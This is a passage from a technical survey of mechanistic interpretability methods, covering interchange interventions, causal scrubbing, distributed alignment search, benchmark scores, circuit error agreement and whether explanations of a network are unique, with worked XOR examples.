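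Fewer than 1,000 programs gave a median overlap of up to 70% in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The team then replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs, starting with the best matches, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% once they had replaced 5 to 10% of the heads.

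In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs was no better than deleting them, by setting their output to zero, until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. In GPT-2, the two methods gave nearly the same results on question-answering tests until about half had been. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token, so a very simple program can match their attention, and they contribute so little that deleting them barely affects the model. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many of the high-scoring programs are not very complex. The heads replaced later provide stronger evidence, because programs did better than deletion there.

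The best program for a head was usually one that the language model had written for a different head. In GPT-2, this was true of 95.8% of heads, and choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap from 46% to 61%. A program that matches a head well may therefore describe a common attention pattern without capturing what is particular to that head.

The programs predict only where a head attends, so even a perfect match would leave most of the procedure unstated. To explain a behaviour, an author would also have to specify what the heads write, what the MLP layers do and which component uses which output.

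The programs also use different inputs than the heads they replace. A Python function could imitate name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small by searching the sentence for the name that occurs only once, but the head relies on signals from the S-inhibition heads. Patching those heads moves its attention to the wrong name, but would have no effect on a function that reads only the text. The function could predict the head's attention on every ordinary sentence and still be wrong about where the head gets its information.

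### Programs from weights and programs from outputs

A program that only matches a model's outputs may follow a completely different procedure. For example, Huang and colleagues decompiled the same model early in training and again at the end. The model's task was to copy strings in which single symbols can repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols cannot, so it had to match the last two symbols to know what came next. The early version made two separate comparisons, one for the current symbol and one for the symbol before it, and added the scores. The final version used an MLP layer to combine three neighbouring symbols into one variable and then compared these combinations. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on long strings, so their outputs gave almost no sign that the procedure had changed.

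Decompilation could distinguish them because it starts from the weights. Each attention and MLP line in a D-RASP program is labelled with the layer it came from, and attention lines are also labelled with the head, so the program includes most of an alignment map. Someone who writes a program to fit the outputs, or builds a network by hand to solve the task, still has to find its variables in the trained network, and they may not be there.

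The program's link to the weights weakens as the program gets shorter. Pruning adds constants that training has adjusted to keep the outputs the same. Huang and colleagues also often split an MLP layer into several new functions, which they fit to the model's behaviour, and they accept or reject the result by its outputs. A 90% match therefore doesn't establish that the model computes every variable in the simplified program. To check a variable, a researcher has to use an interchange intervention, changing the variable in both the program and the network to see whether the outputs still agree.

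## Testing whether the network carries out the stated steps

A program can match a model's answers even if the model computes them differently. For example, the two XOR networks described earlier give the same outputs, but network A's hidden units compute OR and NAND, while network B's compute "a and not b" and "b and not a". An explanation of network B that used network A's procedure would predict every output correctly, even though network B carries out none of the steps in that procedure.

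### What each test establishes

The table lists five kinds of test, ordered from the weakest evidence about the steps to the strongest. It applies each one to the false claim that network B follows procedure A, which computes OR and NAND and combines the results with AND.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass establishes | Procedure A tested on network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output match | Runs the program and the network on the same inputs | They compute the same function on those inputs | Passes on all four inputs |
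| Necessity | Ablates each part that the procedure mentions | The behaviour depends on that part | Passes, since losing any unit causes errors |
| Sufficiency | Ablates everything else | The listed parts can produce the behaviour alone | Passes, since the three units are the whole network |
| Directed dependence | Changes what one part sends to another, as in path patching | The second part uses the first part's output | Passes, since all six connections matter |
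| Match under intervention | Gives an intermediate variable the same new value in procedure and network | The part plays the role that the procedure gives it | Fails |

A network can fail an early test and pass a later one. In GPT-2 small, for example, Chen and colleagues found a chain of three connections that performs most of the indirect-object task by itself, although removing any one of the connections barely reduces the full model's performance.

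*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns requirements like those in the first three rows into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The tests check how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts, but they don't check what the circuit's parts compute.

### Interchange interventions

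An interchange intervention tests the steps by moving one intermediate value from one input to another:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the procedure on the source and record the value of one variable.
3. Run the procedure on the base, but give that variable the recorded value. The result is the predicted output.
4. Do the same in the network, using the activation that the alignment map assigns to the variable.
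5. Check whether the network's output matches the prediction.

We run each network on the base input 0, 0, but replace the value of the first hidden unit, H1, with its value on the source input 1, 1. In procedure A, H1 computes OR, which is 1 on the source. NAND is 1 on the base, so the AND of the two should now be 1. Network A outputs 1. In network B, H1 is 0 on both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output is 0. Both networks normally output 0 on both inputs, so comparing their normal outputs would not have revealed this difference.

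The test is based on causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. They treat both the network and the procedure as causal models, each with a set of variables, the values that each variable can take, and a rule that determines each variable from the others. The procedure is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the procedure's variables gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the procedure.

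Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[N(b, s) = P(b, s)]

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, P(b, s) is the procedure's output after the same swap, and n is the number of pairs. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

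The XOR networks have only 16 pairs, so it is possible to list them all. Each cell gives the output after swapping H1, first for network A and then for network B:

| Base | Source 0, 0 | Source 0, 1 | Source 1, 0 | Source 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

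Network A always does what procedure A predicts, so the procedure's IIA is 100% in that network. In network B, the prediction holds for 10 of 16 pairs, an IIA of 62.5%. Swapping H2 instead gives the same score. Four of the ten agreements are guaranteed because the base and source are identical. Without those pairs, the score drops to 50%.

The score therefore depends heavily on which pairs are tested, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. A researcher who used only the base 0, 1 and sources other than 0, 0 would give procedure A a perfect score in network B.

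An average also doesn't show where the procedure fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes linking two inputs whenever swaps between them work in both directions, then looking for groups of linked inputs. In network B this would link 0, 0 with 1, 0. When b is 0, "a or b" and "a and not b" both reduce to a, so H1 computes OR on these two inputs, and the false explanation is correct for them but not for the full range its author claimed.

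### Causal scrubbing

The swaps so far insert a different value and check for a specific new output. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a test in 2022 that makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the proposed procedure, and a correspondence between their nodes. The test then works backwards from the output:

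1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each part that the hypothesis assigns to a variable, pick another input at random on which the variable has the same value. That part will take its activation from a run on the new input.
3. For parts that supposedly do not matter, pick any input at random.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each important part, until reaching the network's inputs.
5. Run the network with all these replacements, and compare its average performance with that of the intact network.

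Suppose the hypothesis is procedure A and the reference input is (0, 1), on which OR and NAND are both 1. H1's value can be replaced with its value on (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), since OR is 1 on all of them. H2's can be replaced with its value on (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), where NAND is 1. In network A, both values are 1 for every draw, so the output stays correct. In network B, H1's value might come from (1, 1) and H2's from (0, 0), which makes both 0 and the output wrong. Accuracy averaged over every reference input and every possible draw stays at 100% for network A and falls to 61% for network B.

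The method tests claims that a part of the network does not matter. Such a claim usually means that the part carries no relevant information about the input, not that the network would work equally well with the part deleted. The method therefore uses activations from other inputs rather than zeros or averages.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. It checks only which inputs a part treats as equivalent, so the claim that H1 computes "neither input is 1" would score the same as the claim that it computes OR. An overly detailed hypothesis can also pass trivially. If each hidden unit is said to represent the whole input, the only input that agrees with 0, 1 is 0, 1 itself, so nothing changes and either network gets a perfect score.

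### Distributed alignment search

Each variable in the XOR networks has its own unit, but in a language model a variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers first had to guess which activations to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that they could miss a real structure by testing the wrong ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates part of this choice by learning which directions in the activations to swap.

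Suppose two neurons store a variable as their sum and something unrelated as their difference. On the base they are 3 and 1, and on the source 0 and 2. Swapping either neuron alone would alter both quantities. Swapping only along the direction of the sum gives 2 and 0, which has the source's sum (2) and keeps the base's difference (also 2). DAS looks for such directions as follows:

1. Write down the procedure, and choose a variable, a layer, a token position and a number of directions.
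2. For many pairs of base and source, run the procedure with the variable swapped to get the expected answer.
3. Starting from random directions, replace the base activation h_b with h_b + Π(h_s − h_b), where h_s is the source activation and Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions.
4. Run the rest of the model, compare its answer with the expected one, and adjust the directions to bring them closer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
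5. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

A low score may mean only that the researcher picked the wrong layer, position or number of directions, or it may mean that the variable is absent. In network B's hidden layer, for example, the researcher could not find OR with any choice of directions, because both hidden units are 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), while OR is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

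A high score can also mislead, because the training favours any direction that produces the expected answer, whether or not the network normally uses it that way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares copying the directions that DAS learns with the simplest alternative, copying the whole activation from source to base. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to finish a movie review with "terrible" or "great". Copying the whole last state before the output shifted the balance between the two words exactly as far as changing the review itself did, but copying just one learned direction from that state shifted it three times as far.

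Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction found by DAS has three times the effect of the whole state, the rest of the state must have an opposite effect twice as large as the whole state's. In normal operation, the rest of the state therefore always offsets part of that direction's effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect the network itself produces, rather than to make the effect as large as possible. IIA often conceals the problem because it depends only on which answer scores highest. They also found places inside networks where copying a learned direction changed the answer, although copying the whole state had no significant effect. Reports of a DAS result should therefore include the whole-state result for the same place.

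Swaps can also create states that never occur naturally. In network A, taking H1's value from input 0, 0 and H2's from input 1, 1 makes both units 0, which no input does. Network A still follows the procedure, but a larger network might behave in ways that are poor evidence of how it normally works. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues in which such states activated hidden pathways.

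### Current scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) is a public set of tasks for comparing methods. It scores methods separately on finding circuits and on finding causal variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. The tasks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

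In the circuit track, faithfulness is

f = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference, and "empty" is the network with every connection ablated. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. One of the two main scores averages the distance between f and 1 over these sizes, so 0 is perfect. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best methods scored 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder of two sets of science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the best score was 0.18. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner, because the ranking depends on which of the two main scores one uses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since reported a method, RelP, with the best distance score on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

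The variable track uses IIA. The table below gives each method's results at its best layer, as reported by Arad and colleagues and by Muratore and Mathis in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026). The last column gives the highest score in either paper.

| Variable | Model | Random directions | DAS | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2 2B | 26% | 35% | 46% |
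| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 26% | 65% | 65% |
| Position of the right option, questions about colours | Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 93% | 93% |
| Position of the right option, questions about colours | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 91% | 94% |
| Position of the right option, easier science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 88% | 89% |
| Position of the right option, easier science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 84% | 92% |
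| Country of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | not reported | 64% | 79% |

The carry has the lowest scores in the table. Even in Llama, swapping the supposed carry gives the predicted sum only about two times in three. Either these models do not add by carrying, or they spread the carry over more than one place, or the methods are not yet good enough to find it. Nobody could use these results to claim that Llama adds column by column. (Different versions of the benchmark also disagree about the older methods' scores on this task.)

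Versions of DAS with an added non-linear step scored highest for a city's country and for the position of the right option in Llama's colour questions. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method of this kind may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports that another approach, which first divides activations into local regions without using the procedure, beat two other unsupervised methods by 3 to 16 points on the tasks about cities.

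Muratore and Mathis noticed that IIA depends only on the procedure's final output after a swap, not on the steps that produce it. They therefore replaced the procedure with a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce. For the multiple-choice task, the list contains the four option labels, and the rule is to give the label at the source's position. With the same data and amount of training, this worked about as well as DAS. A high IIA for one variable is good evidence that the model holds and uses that variable, but little evidence about the steps before and after it. To support a whole procedure, a researcher has to swap each of its variables, separately and in combination.

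The same paper shows how much a result can depend on the range of inputs. Directions that Muratore and Mathis trained on one set of option labels also worked perfectly on lowercase letters. When the base prompt used digits, the model followed the source's position less than half the time, although it answered 95% of these questions correctly. The model must also get information about the position from somewhere else when the labels are digits.

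Neither track scores explanations of what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks all test whether a method can locate a circuit, and proposes a benchmark for explaining a circuit's components.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

A procedure that always gives the correct answer may describe only the task, not the model. Rival procedures also tend to differ in the mistakes they produce, as with the pupils adding 47 and 38. An explanation should therefore predict which wrong answers the model will give, not just that it will give some.

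The choice of training target can matter. Muratore and Mathis trained one set of directions on the correct answers to science questions, another on the probabilities Gemma-2 2B gave to the four options, and a third only on the option the model gave the highest probability. They then swapped activations from questions the model had got wrong. The directions trained on the model's probabilities transferred its wrong answer in 86% of cases, compared with 79% for those trained on its most likely option and 72% for those trained on the correct answers.

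Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether published circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They measured how often a circuit gives the model's answer when the model is right (correct agreement) and how often it gives the same wrong answer when the model is wrong (error agreement). On the indirect-object task, they took the answer to be whichever of the two names in the sentence had the higher logit. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher logit in 884 of 100,000 sentences, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time and reproduce none of its mistakes.

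Zhang and colleagues tested the circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, along with circuits from three automatic searches. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched the model's answer on between 97.3% and 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only between 11.4% and 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since there are just two names to choose from, the circuits gave the right answer on most of the sentences where the model went wrong. This happened even though the automatic searches were set up to match the model's full output probabilities, not the correct answers.

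| Circuit | Size | Error agreement, mean ablation | Error agreement, resample ablation | Correct agreement, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 91.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8% | 24.8% | 91.5% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7% | 51.4% | 97.8% |
| Edge Pruning (average of three) | 256 to 268 connections | 11.4% | 17.6% | 93.7% |

The hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation, measured by average logit difference. This standard score did not reveal how poorly the circuit matches the network's errors. The three-step summary of the circuit does even worse, with an error agreement of zero, because it is always right on these sentences.

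Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing computations. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the hand-made circuit and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model had got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with a similar structure gave error agreement of 17% to 41%. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name until correct agreement fell by the same amount gave only 20%. The 63 additions therefore reproduce particular errors and do not just make the circuit wrong more often.

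They traced the 137 newly reproduced errors to two influences that the original circuit had left out. The first is the object being given. After "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly prefers "Courtney". The restored heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which changes where the name movers attend. Inserting only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Giving the restored heads information about "snack" in place of the actual object brought back the correct name in 107 cases. The second is five heads in the first layer, which change how the correct name is represented in the input to the name movers. Inserting that change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

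A written procedure for this task would therefore need a step where the object affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues have not established which property of the object matters, so nobody can yet state the rule for that step.

Errors might be hard to reproduce simply because the model was nearly undecided, so that any small disturbance would change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similar margin. On indirect objects, the hand-made circuit under mean ablation still matched 94.9% of the correct answers in these pairs but only 14.8% of the errors. The gap closed on some science questions. For the harder set in Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those with similarly small margins, which was below its 54.9%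 on errors. Near-ties can therefore explain why this circuit matched fewer errors than correct answers overall, without any missing mechanism.

The type of ablation also changes the scores. Under resample ablation, the hand-made circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but the circuit loses some of the correct answers. A smaller gap between correct and error agreement is not always an improvement. In another task, where a four-layer model has to supply the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, switching the hand-made circuit from mean to resample ablation cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement fell from 77% to 47%. Reports of error agreement should therefore include correct agreement and the type of ablation.

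Giving errors half the total weight in one automatic search raised agreement on errors only from 9.3% to 37.0%, and lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. One circuit for the Python task matched errors slightly more often than correct answers under mean ablation, so the failure is not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues traced the causes of errors for only one circuit, and they regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

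## When several algorithms pass the same tests

An interchange intervention can show that a procedure is wrong. If a procedure passes, a different one might still pass the same test.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests rule out all but one explanation, a property they call identifiability, after a similar idea in statistics. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and measured how often more than one explanation passed.

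"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" distinguishes two ways of looking for an explanation. In "where-then-what", a researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. In "what-then-where", a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for activations that behave like its variables, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

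Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR. For where-then-what, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept the 85 that got every answer right. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron, counting its activation as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For what-then-where, they tried only two formulas for XOR. Both fitted, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network with an IIA of 100%.

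In another XOR network of the same size, a single circuit had 24 interpretations. The table compares two of them, leaving out a neuron that neither uses to produce the output:

| Neuron | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| P, first layer | NAND: 0 only if both inputs are 1 | NOR: 1 only if both inputs are 0 |
| Q, first layer | NOR | NAND |
| R, second layer | 0 only if P is 1 and Q is 0 | 0 only if Q is 1 and P is 0 |
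| Output | The opposite of R | The opposite of R |

Both explanations give the right answer on all four inputs, but they assign opposite roles to P and Q. This is possible because P has three levels of activation. It is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and in between when exactly one is 1. A threshold of −0.003 makes P a NAND gate, and a threshold of 0.321 makes it a NOR gate. The search allowed only two values per variable, which ruled out describing P as a rough count of the 1s.

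The totals overstate the disagreement, since some of the 24 interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Even so, as Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit interpretations are undercounted because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

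Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. But when the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, but the two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggest that at least part of the problem persists in language models.

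### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Méloux's team used very simple alignment maps, with one threshold per neuron in the where-then-what search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complex as the researcher likes. They allowed any reversible function of a layer's activations, followed by a division of the result into one part per variable. They proved that for any algorithm that solves a task, and any network that meets five assumptions, some map of this kind makes the two agree on every interchange intervention. The assumptions are:

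- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

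The second assumption explains much of the result. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. It can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm's variable would be, and, after a swap, produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

XOR network B from the earlier examples violates this assumption, which is why no map could recover OR from it. Larger networks rarely violate it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs on a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

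They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia language models and the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one variable, recording whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, it reached an IIA of 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance.

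The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map. In a different task, a network had to compare two pairs of items and decide whether both pairs matched or both differed. One candidate algorithm stored only the first item and did everything else in the last step. A non-linear map for this algorithm got about 50% on new inputs, no better than guessing. When fitted to only 1,000 examples, the map scored over 99% on those examples, so it could memorise the right swaps but not generalise.

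### An older worry about rocks and walls

Philosophers had a similar problem long before interpretability research. As Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer. John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Suppose a program goes from state 1 to state 2 and back to state 1. A rock also passes through physical states as its atoms move and its temperature changes. Someone could label the rock's first and third states "1" and its second state "2", and by Putnam's argument the rock would then have run the program.

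Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but reveals the need for a better account of implementation. He required the system to have separate parts corresponding to parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them. The labelled rock does not meet this condition, because the labels don't specify what would have happened if one part had been in a different state. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* notes that defenders of computational theories of mind generally respond this way, by placing extra constraints on the mapping.

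Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the theorem about neural networks is a stronger version of the old argument. Its maps satisfy the causal condition because an intervention on the network has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. Causal evidence is therefore not enough if the map is unrestricted.

### Limiting the map

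The most direct response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. Sutter's team tested this on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task involves three comparisons, u, v and w, each true or false, and there are two obvious ways to combine them:

- (u and v) or (v and w)
- v and (u or w)

The two formulas always give the same answer, but the first needs the intermediate values "u and v" and "v and w", while the second needs v and "u or w". The team trained one network to use the first procedure and to store its intermediate values in the second layer. With linear maps, the first procedure had an IIA of about 100% in that layer, and the second about 75%. In a network trained to use the second procedure, the first scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, both procedures scored nearly perfectly in both networks, so those scores could not be used to determine which procedure a network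 was using.

This is good evidence for linear maps, but a linear map would miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. That may be partly because most studies search only for linear representations.

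Sutter's team call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may overlook a real variable, while one who allows any map can find variables that the network does not use. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable. Even linear maps sometimes gave an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had themselves learned some of the task.

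Simple maps do not guarantee a unique explanation either, as the XOR networks with one threshold per neuron show. Limiting the map's complexity is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Anyone proposing a map should also report how the score changes with the map's complexity, and what score the same kind of map gets on a network with random weights.

### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised the right swaps should fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the indirect-object experiments, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When Sutter's team tested with entirely new names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model it still scored 100%, and a linear map also did fairly well. Testing with new names therefore revealed a false result that testing with the original names had not.

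Generalisation also has practical value. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those they had studied, in tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the model has computed the key variables of a known mechanism, and the other uses the values of those variables to predict whether the answer will be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods that ignore the causal role of the features they use.

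But generalisation cannot settle every choice between procedures. In the experiment with u, v and w, both procedures still passed when the non-linear maps were tested on new inputs, with almost perfect scores. Those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, so inputs that differed more from it might have separated the two. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a researcher who has tested them all has no new ones on which to test generalisation.

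### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps a unique explanation is unnecessary. Méloux's team consider the view that several can be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

Explanations X and Y predict the same output for every ordinary input but disagree about what some changes to P will do, so they do not fit this precedent. Accepting both is reasonable only for uses on which they agree, such as predicting the network's answers to ordinary inputs. Someone who plans to edit P has to know which is right.

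An algorithm's usefulness also depends on how complex the map is. The algorithm mapped onto a random Pythia model can, in a sense, guide intervention, because the map converts each change in the algorithm into a change in the activations that has the predicted effect. But someone who understood only the algorithm would not know how to change the model.

### Combining kinds of evidence

Méloux's team also suggest asking for several kinds of evidence. In the network with explanations X and Y, where-then-what produced 114,230 interpretations across 59 circuits. What-then-where, which also requires the right response to interventions, was applied to 56 formulas for XOR. Four fitted, in a total of 12 placements. The two searches are not directly comparable, because the second covered only formulas made from AND, OR and NOT. Still, most of the interpretations from the first search had passed no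 intervention test, and adding one can rule out many of them.

Agreement between tests is most informative when the tests would fail for different reasons. If two interchange experiments use the same flexible map, that map can make both of them wrong. A prediction about the model's mistakes, or about the effect of editing a weight, does not depend on the map in the same way. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux's team question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different procedure.

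### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept much of the theorem's conclusion but deny that it makes explanation trivial. For them, a network implements an algorithm if a map of some permitted class recovers the algorithm's variables and causal relations from the network. If every map is permitted, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. They think this weak notion of implementation is still worth having because it guarantees that someone could in principle control the network in the algorithm's terms, though it does not guarantee a good explanation.

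They illustrate the difference with a task that compares two pairs. A child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. The natural procedure computes B1, whether the shapes match, and B2, whether the faces match, then checks whether B1 and B2 are equal. A different circuit computes D1, whether the shapes match, and D2, the final answer worked out directly from all four items, then outputs D2.

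B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal, so a suitable map can recover B2 from the second circuit. With that map, the second circuit implements the natural procedure, although no part of it compares the faces separately. To imitate a change in B1, an experimenter would have to set D1 and replace the rule for D2 with one that depends only on the faces. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented.

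The two circuits would probably differ in what they could learn next. If the child uses the natural procedure and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same comparison should work when arrows replace the faces. The second circuit has no separate comparison to reuse. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that people usually want explanations so they can predict behaviour on new inputs, the effects of further training, and performance on tasks that nobody has fully defined. An algorithm is more likely to predict these if its variables correspond to representations that the system uses.

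This distinction is helpful, but it does not determine which maps a researcher should allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right choice to vary between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. On their account, the claim that a model implements an algorithm is also incomplete until its author specifies the maps. An algorithmic explanation in the sense used here requires more than the weak notion does, because the network itself must carry out the steps.

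### One algorithm in different words

Some explanations that seem to compete differ only in notation. Two of the four formulas that fitted the XOR network can use the same two neurons, P and Q. In one, P computes OR and Q computes NAND, and in the other, P computes NOR and Q computes AND. The only difference is which activation level counts as 1, so both formulas predict the same result for every swap.

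*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a general criterion: two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva, who wrote it, turned this into a test that compares two models without first stating what algorithm either one uses:

1. Make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the procedure intact.
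2. Measure how well a linear function can convert one model's activations into another's.
3. Check how often a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If the two models share a procedure, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other model's about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

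They tried the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks that used the same procedure scored high. Pairs that sorted in different ways averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The score can therefore show partial similarity, which a yes-or-no answer would not.

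On the indirect-object task, average congruity within the Pythia and GPT-2 families was 0.73 and 0.92, but between the two families it was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. It is also compatible with Schiffman's evidence of a common flow of information in several models, since models can share a general flow and differ in the details. A few GPT-2 and Pythia models were more alike than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

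Whether two models use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the interpretations include. An interpretation that gives only inputs and outputs applies to every model that solves the task, while one that includes every weight applies only to a model and its exact copies. For example, a program that sorts in ascending order and one that sorts in descending order are the same when described as "sort, then check", but their individual comparisons differ. Anyone who says that two models use the same algorithm should specify the level of detail.

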